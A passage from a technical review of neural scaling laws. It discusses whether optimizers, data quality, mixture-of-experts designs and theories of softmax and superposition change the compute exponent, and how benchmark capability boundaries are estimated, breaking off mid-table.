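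Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that optimizers can change the exponent. They studied networks with fixed random features, in which only the final weights learn. On data that they consider statistically similar to language, loss fell with the number of features at an exponent of 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under a stand-in for Muon. But training only the final weights is a linear regression, so if there are more examples than features, every method that runs long enough reaches the same solution. Gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps at every size, so the gap may reflect incomplete training. Ramani and Jain disagree, arguing that the optimizer changes the long-run relationship as well as the speed of training. They propose a test on language models but have not yet run it.

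Two studies have fitted the Chinchilla equation to language models separately for each optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) covers AdamW and Muon. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) covers five optimizers, with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The last column below gives α_C, calculated from the published α_N and α_D.

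| Source | Optimizer | α_N | α_D | E | α_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 |
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 |

In the 2025 fits, the parameter and data exponents differ between optimizers, but the differences almost cancel in α_C. The paper notes that its equations predict a higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at seven billion parameters. The predicted losses are about 2.573 and 2.571, a gap smaller than the typical errors of the two fits (0.005 and 0.003), so the equations cannot establish which optimizer would reach the lower loss. They also give Muon the higher irreducible loss, E, which makes little sense if E is a property of the text.

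Volkova and colleagues explain why such estimates vary. When they left out one training run at a time and refitted, the coefficient and exponent changed together, and very different pairs predicted nearly the same losses. AdamW's exponent differs more between the two studies than AdamW's and Muon's exponents differ within either study. Volkova and colleagues therefore estimate the exponents from AdamW runs, assume that they hold for every optimizer, and fit a separate rescaling of N and D for each of the others. This made the estimates steadier and the extrapolations more accurate. These improvements support shared exponents as a working assumption, but they don't test whether the exponents are equal, because the model assumes that they are.

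Other results also fit a change in the coefficient. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) modified Adam and Muon to use separate learning rates for the length and direction of the weights. On large models, the method reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute and kept an advantage across a wide range of compute. No experiment on well-tuned language models has shown that an optimizer changes α_C, though the fits are too imprecise to exclude a change of 0.01.

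### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than a dense model for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain from earlier studies instead of training such models themselves. They therefore assumed that the architecture improves the scaling law's coefficient and not its exponent.

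More recent work suggests that the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) models the advantage over dense networks as the share of active experts raised to a power that contains the logarithm of compute. When that share is fixed, the gain is a power of compute, as it would be for two scaling curves with different exponents. The researchers fitted the formula to configurations with gains below sixfold, and it also described configurations with larger gains. In the theory presented in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adding experts mainly changes constants rather than exponents under some conditions, so whether the gain grows may depend on how designers enlarge the model.

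The size of the gain is unsettled. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares two published estimates, a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. If the gain grows with compute, these cannot both lie on one curve, because the smaller gain is at the larger compute. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than it supports any particular exponent.

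Even less is known about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Forethought expects the value of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model must solve some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving at a lower level. It calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Nobody has published a clean curve of gain against compute. A good experiment would be hard to run because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in the training set, for which there is no agreed measure.

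### Images, simulations and text

Comparisons across domains predate the Kaplan law. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Gundlach and colleagues cite it among the studies in which changing the architecture barely changed the exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to images, video and mathematics, using transformers throughout. The best model size grows as compute to the power *a*, and they described *a* as nearly universal. Domains with the same *a* can still have very different compute exponents.

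The data exponents in a recent physics study lie far outside the range for text. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to infer three properties of a thin magnetic material from simulated images of its magnetisation. They used between 224 and 114,688 training examples and averaged over 20 networks at each setting. The table compares their data exponents with those for text. In it, θ, J and D denote the three magnetic properties, so D does not mean data.

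| What the network predicts | Measure of error | Data exponent α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Next token of web text (Chinchilla and its refit) | Loss above E | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Categories, in earlier classification studies | Varies | Usually below 1 |
| Magnetic property θ | Mean squared error | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Magnetic property J | Mean squared error | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Magnetic property D | Mean squared error | 1.2 to 1.8 |

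Part of the contrast comes from squaring the error, which doubles its exponent. The typical size of the error in J falls with an exponent of 0.4 to 0.9. The tasks also differ, because a simulated image largely determines the right answer, while the start of a sentence does not determine the rest. Even so, fitting error could not plausibly turn 0.3 into 1.5, so the gap is strong evidence against a single exponent for all kinds of data.

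The exponent also varied within one type of network on one task. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers improved more slowly with data than those with three to five, and beyond three layers the exponent changed little. Wider networks usually had higher exponents. For J, the exponent rose by about 0.42 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Changing the activation function changed the exponent by at most 3% for J but by up to 28% for D.

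Much of this variation could come from curvature. A small network runs out of capacity as the dataset grows, so its error flattens and a straight line through the points has a shallower slope. The Chinchilla equation accounts for this with a separate term for model size, but Čadež and Kim fitted each network's curve without one. Their lines also stopped fitting above about 28,000 examples, by which point the error for θ had approached the computer's numerical precision. These are effective exponents, and they may not persist even within the same laboratory.

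Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested whether a single equation, with constants fitted afresh each time, works across domains. They were interested in settings where data is scarce and a model sees the same examples repeatedly. Their equation, with one exponent renamed, is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^(α_N) + b/T^(α_T) + c·N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting, which worsens when a large model has few distinct examples. When data is plentiful and h is small, the equation reduces to Chinchilla's.

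Bryant and Liu fitted both equations to smaller training runs in four domains, then used the fits to predict the results of about the largest tenth of runs. The table shows their prediction errors, converted to percentages.

| Data | Type of network | Error, Chinchilla equation | Error, extended equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Multilayer perceptron | 39% | 14% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | Residual network | 17% | 9% |
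| Simulated flow through porous material | Fourier neural operator | 38% | 18% |
| Simple stories | Transformer | 18% | 20% |

The extended equation did better in three of the four domains, so its form carries over to a useful degree, but its constants do not. Bryant and Liu warn that the fitted values depend on the architecture, the training recipe and even how one counts parameters, and they advise refitting for each new setting. The remaining errors are also large. On five published sets of language model results, the same equation's typical error in this test was about 0.5% to 6.5%.

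### Filtered and rewritten web text

For forecasting language models, it matters more whether the exponent changes when developers clean up their text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built QualityPajama, 23 datasets derived from the same web crawl. Fourteen were filtered, for example to remove near-duplicates, offensive pages or garbled text. In the other nine, a language model rewrote some or all of the documents as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. The team trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla equation separately for each dataset.

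The paper concludes that changes to the data shift exponents as well as coefficients. Better text did not always mean a steeper curve. When the researchers applied filters in sequence, one exponent rose after they removed offensive pages, fell after they removed garbled text and again after they removed pages with few important links, then rose after they removed duplicates. The paper's equation attaches this exponent to data, but its text calls it the model exponent. The best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by orders of magnitude, and the ranking of the datasets changed with scale.

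The paper convincingly warns that a small experiment can favour a dataset that would be a poor choice for a large model. Its claim about exponents is less secure, because the fits show the same pattern that Volkova and colleagues found. Across the filtered datasets, coefficients and exponents rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.88 for one pair and 0.96 for the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some real shifts in the coefficient may therefore appear as shifts in the exponent, or the reverse. The paper also plots the irreducible loss, E, on a scale that extends down to 10^(−45), which is effectively zero and implausible for human writing. Underestimating E lowers the fitted exponents.

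Ardalani and colleagues partly address this concern by evaluating the models on 21 kinds of text, from email to patents. The curves for different filters stayed consistently separate. But each evaluation used the same trained models, so an accident of training would show up in all of them. The rankings were also much more stable between evaluations for the rewritten datasets than for the filtered ones. For the two exponents, the average rank correlations were 0.76 and 0.91 for rewritten text, and 0.46 and 0.32 for filtered text.

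Exponents probably do shift between versions of web text, but by an amount that the current fits cannot pin down.

### Consequences for estimates of progress

If exponents depend on the data, comparisons that hold the training text fixed leave out the effect of changes in training data over time. Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

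At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Patel and Han regard the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The compute multipliers overlap more than this suggests, since the separate gains multiply to 44, but the joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. This shortfall is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined changes to the network.

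These multipliers were measured at one small scale and don't directly measure α_C. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb poor text without losing much capacity, and that some improvements to recipes matter more at large scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, makes the stronger claim that filtering helps at low compute but eventually does harm. If so, measurements at 10^19 FLOP overstate the value of data at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* nonetheless suggests that most measured software progress so far may have come from better data and from a few changes whose value grows with compute.

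If efficiency gains grow with compute, they would slow if compute stopped increasing. Forethought's essay estimates by how much, using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. It finds that efficiency improved 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 when compute follows its actual path, but 155 times when compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubles about every 13 months instead of about every seven, which would make a legal limit on the size of training runs stay effective for longer than forecasters have assumed. The essay also notes that the opposite could be true, because larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. The rate of discovery at past scales would then be a poor guide to the rate at a higher, fixed level of compute.

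## Theories of what sets the exponent

Published fits disagree too much to settle whether α_C is the same for every kind of text, but a theory could help by predicting when the exponent should change. In one account, the exponents come from regularities in the training data, so different text gives different exponents. In the other, they come from how networks produce probabilities and store concepts, so new text changes only the coefficients. Models trained on encyclopedia articles and models trained on children's stories should therefore have different exponents under the first account and the same exponents under the second.

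### Learning common patterns first

Some patterns in text, such as a capital letter after a full stop, help with prediction very often. Others, such as the plot of an obscure novel, rarely do. If a network learns the common patterns first, each new pattern helps less often than the last, so progress slows.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this intuition into a formula. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. They rank the pieces by how often they are useful and assume that the frequency of the k-th piece is

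p_k ∝ k^(−(1+z)),

where z describes how steeply frequency falls with rank. If every piece lowers the loss equally whenever it applies, a network that knows the n most common pieces loses out only on the rest:

L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(1+z)) over all k > n, which is approximately n^(−z)/z.

With z = 0.34, doubling the number of learned pieces cuts the loss above E by 21%.

If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and α_N = z. The data exponent requires a second assumption, that a piece must appear some minimum number of times in the training data for a network to learn it. The k-th piece appears about D·p_k times in D tokens, so the rank n of the rarest piece learned satisfies n^(1+z) ∝ D. This gives α_D = z/(1+z), and the formula for α_C then gives α_C = z/(2+z).

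In this model, the compute exponent persists only if z does. If a change in the training text lowered z from 0.34 to 0.30, α_C would fall from 0.145 to 0.130. After a millionfold increase in compute, the loss above E would be 23% higher than with the old exponent.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with z = 0.4. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) varied the steepness of an artificial frequency distribution, and the data exponent moved from about 0.23 to 0.52, as the same formula predicts. These results show that the frequency distribution can set the exponent in artificial data.

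Evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights in a small language model they affected, treating each group as a rough stand-in for one piece of knowledge. Group size fell with rank with a slope of −1.24. They had expected −1.08, because the loss of the open Pythia language models fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, but they counted the result as agreement because they put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more. However, 0.083 is an exponent for total loss, whereas the theory concerns loss above E. Chinchilla's α_N of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34, which is even closer to the measurement. Because the measured slope is consistent with exponents of both 0.08 and 0.34, it is only weak evidence about the value of z.

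The model also predicts that α_D should be smaller than α_N, which can be tested without identifying the pieces. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) traces the data formula to earlier work by Hutter and derives it as one limit of a broader theory, in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel.

### Predicting the data exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable quantities instead of a list of all the patterns in a language, which nobody can compile.

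One exponent, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the gap between that uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The other exponent, κ, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls with distance. For tokens n places apart, it falls as n^(−κ), where κ replaces the paper's own symbol.

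A network can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, the noise in an estimated correlation is about D^(−1/2). The longest usable distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

n*^(−κ) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2κ)).

If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance and can use nothing beyond it, the remaining excess loss is n*^(−γ). The data exponent is therefore

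α_D = γ/(2κ).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | κ | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text lets a network use context about 3.7 times longer.

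The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their errors for all eight WikiText points, and for fits to as many as ten of the first 12 TinyStories points. The researchers also plotted separate loss curves for predictions from one preceding token, two, and so on. The curves nearly coincided after they were rescaled using γ and κ. This is a better test than the data collapse for firms, which used each size group's own measured volatility, because here the exponents came from separate measurements and changing them much made the match visibly worse. The exception was one type of transformer, whose TinyStories curves matched best with κ between 0.6 and 0.7.

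The formula has no adjustable parameters, but choosing its inputs required some judgement. There are too many different long contexts to count, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model. In WikiText, correlations follow two different slopes, and the researchers used the slope for distances up to about 32 tokens.

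The results are stronger evidence that the exponents for these texts are below 0.2 than that the exponents differ from each other. The two predictions differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of 0.028, so they could be equal. The experiments also cover contexts of only up to a few tens of tokens, while current models use contexts thousands of times longer.

Another concern is that the theory describes loss above the irreducible loss E, while the rescaled curves and the power-law fits for γ use total loss. Omitting E made Kaplan's exponents too low, and the same could have happened here. For example, if the true α_D were one third and E were 1.7, total loss would have a local slope of 0.185 at a loss of 3.8. The predicted and measured exponents could then agree even though both were too low.

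### A fixed exponent for training time

Liu and Gore base their universality hypothesis on separate mechanisms for training time, model width and model depth. The mechanism for time involves the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To put nearly all the probability on one token, a network must give that token a much higher score than the others.

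In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer network that already ranks the possible answers correctly and only has to spread out its scores. Let λ be the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two best answers have nearly equal scores. The share of inputs that are close calls is proportional to 1/λ, so

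L − E ∝ 1/λ.

Training changes λ at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 1/λ². Therefore

dλ/dτ ∝ 1/λ², so λ³ ∝ τ and L − E ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. Increasing τ eightfold halves the loss above E. When a model sees each token once and the learning-rate schedules are comparable, τ is roughly proportional to D, so α_D is also about one third.

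This derivation does not depend on the frequencies of patterns, but it does require close calls to remain common however narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues, who found the same tuned data exponent with several optimizers, note that the exponent would exceed one third if close calls became rare. If the density of close calls fell to zero in proportion to the margin, the steps above would give L − E ∝ 1/λ² and an exponent of one half.

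In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) reached an exponent of one third through a separate analysis. They found compatible results for handwritten digits and for Pythia, but urged caution in comparing exact exponents because Pythia is far more complicated than a one-layer network.

In the output layer of a language model, the derivation may apply only over a narrow range of λ. It requires λ to be large but still well below its final value. Liu and colleagues estimate that this range starts near 4.55 and that matching the uncertainty of real text requires a λ of at least 6.87. Growing from 4.55 to 6.87 is only a 1.5-fold increase, which takes about 3.4 times as much training. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores may not. In Pythia, the output scores stopped spreading partway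 through training, yet the loss kept falling with an exponent near one third.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) proposes that the one-third law arises in a transformer's attention heads, which also use softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets. In a small network with one softmax in the middle and another at the end, the loss followed the one-third law whenever either softmax had to produce a sharply peaked distribution. Late in Pythia's training, the scores in some attention heads were still growing with an exponent near one third. The proposed bottleneck moved from the output layer to attention within a year, while the exponent stayed the same, so the exponent seems better established than any explanation of it.

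### Width, depth and the one-sixth law

A model's width, m, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally. Language models must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with a few thousand numbers at most. They do this by superposition, giving concepts overlapping directions. When many directions share m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that the resulting interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m.

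Their small model can behave as either account predicts. When it represented only the most common features, the width exponent was about z, as in the quantization model. When it represented all of them, the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2z, so it stays near 1 until z exceeds one half. In real text, a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which puts z near zero. Across four families of open language models, they measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

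Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that most middle layers of Pythia make small changes of similar size. If each layer makes a noisy estimate of the same correction, averaging the estimates across a depth of ℓ layers leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path, the loss would eventually fall as ℓ^(−3). Successive changes in Pythia were only weakly related, which favours the averaging explanation. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the earlier paper does not explain why the layers are similar, and that in a theory of simplified, linear attention the depth exponent depends on the data.

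Liu and Gore add the three losses together:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ are coefficients that may depend on the data and architecture. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when c_m/m is twice c_ℓ/ℓ, so the best ratio of width to depth is constant. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and both losses fall as N^(−1/3). Replacing τ with D gives

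L = E + c_N·N^(−1/3) + c_D·D^(−1/3).

This is the Chinchilla equation with equal exponents, so at the best split of a compute budget the two penalties are equal. Each is then the square root of their product, (c_N·c_D)^(1/2)·(ND)^(−1/6). Since ND = C/6, adding the two gives

L − E = 2·(c_N·c_D)^(1/2)·(6/C)^(1/6).

The compute exponent is therefore one sixth. Ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by 32%, and a million times the compute reduces it by 90%. Better data or a better architecture lowers c_N or c_D but doesn't change the exponent.

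### Fits to three model families

Liu and Gore compared the formula with Pythia, with the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and with Farseer, a separate set of language models. Most of their fits impose the theoretical exponents and estimate only the coefficients and E. They then let the exponents vary as a check:

| Models | Exponent | Predicted | Fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
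| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Fits that leave the exponent free are better evidence than fits that impose it, because a curve with an imposed exponent can follow the data well even if another exponent would do better. The free fits broadly support the hypothesis. Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors too low, so the hypothesis fails a strict statistical test there. But Farseer's two exponents together imply an α_C of 0.161, and using one sixth instead would change the predicted loss above E by only 8% after a millionfold increase in compute, which is accurate enough for most forecasts.

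The free fits depend partly on the theory. Liu and Gore left out the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, arguing that the power laws hold only for well-trained models. They chose these cut-offs by minimising the errors of the fits with imposed exponents, which may have favoured runs that suit the theory. The estimates also depend on the choice of runs and fitting method. In the earlier paper on depth, Liu and colleagues used about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and obtained a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 rather than 0.34 ± 0.01.

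The evidence for width and depth in Pythia is even weaker, since Liu and Gore fitted three constants to six models. Their test of the one-sixth law also assumes the theory. They imposed exponents of one third to find the best model size at each compute level, then fitted a line with an exponent of one sixth to the resulting seven Chinchilla points. The line fits almost perfectly, but they did not let α_C vary in that test.

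The coefficients are less settled than the exponents, even though Liu and Gore expect them to matter most for improving models. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, and cubing magnifies small errors in the ratio. Their Chinchilla fit with separate width and depth terms gives 36 tokens per parameter, while their simpler fit with a single term for model size gives 24.

### Early and late training

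Liu and Gore propose that each account holds at a different stage of training, which would reconcile the low data exponents seen early with the later values near one third. Early on, a network's predictions are spread over many tokens, so softmax behaves almost like a linear function and the statistics of the data control the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked, and the exponent follows the one-third law.

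This would explain why small experiments often give low exponents. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had α_C near 0.09, well below one sixth, and their losses were still far above E. The same explanation implies that forecasts from small runs would be too pessimistic, because the curve steepens later.

The proposal risks being untestable because almost any low exponent could count as "early". To avoid this, researchers need to specify where the change happens before they fit the curve, for example by measuring how peaked the output and attention distributions are. Liu and Gore's cut-offs depend on the fit.

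The two data exponents also come from different kinds of experiment. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of text rather than by size or compute, while the one-third law describes continued training on fresh text. The exponents need not be equal, even at the same stage.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts agree about some changes and disagree about others.

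| Change or comparison | Exponents inherited from data | Exponents fixed by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Different text, same network | Exponents change with the text's statistics | Only coefficients change |
| New transformer design, same text | Little or no change in most versions | Only coefficients change |
| A network without sharply peaked softmax outputs or attention | No specific change predicted | Exponents may change |
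| More passes over the same text | Gains stop at a limit set by the amount of text | Gains continue if the text is diverse enough |
| α_N compared with α_D | α_D is smaller in the quantization model | Both are one third |

Stable exponents across transformer generations therefore do not favour either account. The agreement among Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer is weaker evidence for a fixed mechanism than it looks, because all three were trained on broad collections of text. If those collections have similar statistics, the data account also predicts similar exponents.

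Existing results count against the simplest version of the data account. With Farseer's α_N of 0.30, the quantization model predicts an α_D of 0.23, far below the measured 0.349. The refit of Chinchilla also has α_D slightly above α_N, though other published fits have the opposite order. Loss can also follow a power law when the data does not. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments by Barkeshli and others that found this in networks trained on random walks over graphs.

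Strict universality also has problems. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to have the same exponents as dense models, but *Towards Greater Leverage* reports a growing advantage over dense models, which implies different exponents. Exponents also vary in QualityPajama's filtered web text, which favours the data account, although errors in the coefficients could have caused some of this variation.

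*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, describes fitted exponents as depending more on the data distribution than on architectural details, and says current theory only partly explains this. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier findings that exponents barely change with lower data quality but do change with other characteristics of the data. These comparisons cover many kinds of data and networks, so they do not rule out a common exponent for large language models.

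Both groups take the word "universality" from physics but use it differently. Liu and Gore use it to mean that exponents are the same across a wide range of texts. Cagnetta and colleagues mean that many deep networks share an exponent on a given text, and that the exponent changes with the text. The physicists who studied firms appealed to universality in a similar way, and some later concluded that β depends on a firm's internal structure, though that history is not evidence about neural networks.

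The most direct test would train one transformer design on several texts for which γ/(2κ) differs clearly, continue well into the late stage, and fit E and the data exponent freely for each text. A hundredfold increase in data should be enough to distinguish the exponents, since an exponent of 0.185 would leave 43% of the initial gap between the loss and E, while one third would leave 22%. Artificial texts might be the best choice, because researchers could calculate E exactly instead of estimating it from the same curve. Training would still have to run long enough, because the one-layer network that Lee and colleagues trained needed more data to reach an exponent of one third when its inputs had a strong power-law structure.

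## Benchmark scores of released models over time

Theories of the exponent concern loss, but people usually compare generations of models by benchmark scores. Even if α_C never changed, the same compute could produce different scores in different years, because the relationship between loss and correct answers might change and because developers keep revising post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

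### From loss to correct answers

A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 30% chooses correctly if the wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%, although its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in converting probabilities into accuracy weakened the link between performance and scale. Forecasting accuracy would require predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, as well as that of the right one.

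Many researchers have fitted simple curves of accuracy against loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from one such study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the models tested, since small models often score near chance on tasks that larger ones can do.

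The curves also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. When they used C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, lay on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they used computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training text looked better. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three showed different trends. In one case, the trend disappeared because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

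Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether curves that predict accuracy from loss carry over to new model families. They fitted an S-curve for each of 66 tasks, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The errors were about four times larger on Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, than on repeat runs of the original models. Poor forecasts of loss cannot explain this, because the researchers used the true loss. Allowing a bend in the curve did not solve the problem.

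An alternative to fitting S-curves is a neural network that uses the first 20% of a training run to predict accuracy for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curves. About nine tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible model with the run's earlier accuracies as input, and the rest came from adding the run's losses on individual tokens. The method cannot predict a model's scores before training begins.

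Another approach is to relate scores directly to compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this using models that other groups had already released, which avoids the cost of training a new series. They summarised performance on many benchmarks with a few underlying capability factors. Later, Zhang and colleagues found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation in their own benchmark data, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

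### Estimating a capability boundary

Zhang and colleagues study what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute rather than what they typically achieve. Each of their observations pairs a finished model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model, the version that exists before post-training. Many finished models share a base model, so they have the same compute but different scores. With z as the base-ten logarithm of compute, the capability boundary is

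q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where y₀ is the floor, y₀ + H is the ceiling, a shifts the curve sideways and b is its slope.

The researchers fit a curve that only 2% of models exceed, whereas an ordinary fit would pass through the middle of the scores. They penalize each model by its gap from the curve, multiplied by 0.98 if the model scores above the curve and by 0.02 if it scores below. Raising the curve slightly then reduces the penalty for each model above it 49 times as fast as it increases the penalty for each model below. The two effects balance when 49 models are below the curve for each one above, which puts 98% of models below it.

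The best score at each level of compute would be a worse target because it tends to rise as people submit more models, even if methods do not improve, and because one odd model can determine it. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%.

The main test uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran thousands of open models through the same six benchmarks. The first period ends in June 2024, and the next three last three months each. The coverage error is the share of one period's models that fall below the previous period's boundary, minus the intended 98%. A negative error means that more than 2% of the newer models beat the boundary.

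The errors stayed within two points on four benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). On MATH Level 5, more new models than intended beat the boundary, most clearly in the earliest comparison. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, showed a smaller shift. The largest errors were in a few medium-to-high ranges of compute.

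Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries generally remained above the best new scores, except in mathematics. The mathematics boundary rose mainly among models with the most compute and hardly moved among smaller ones, so it became steeper as well as higher.

### How much the coverage test can detect

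A boundary can have the wrong slope and still pass the test. At most 100% of models can fall below it, so the coverage error can never exceed +2 points. This is within the two-point tolerance, so a boundary that is far too high still passes, and only one that is too low can fail. The fitting penalty is a second check because it also counts the distance to models below the curve, and it too remained stable on the four benchmarks.

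Coverage depends only weakly on slope, as the comparison with simpler curves shows. The table gives averages over all six benchmarks and the three pairs of periods.

| Boundary fitted to the earlier period | Fitting penalty, next period | Size of coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line that ignores compute | 0.0062 | 3.6 points |
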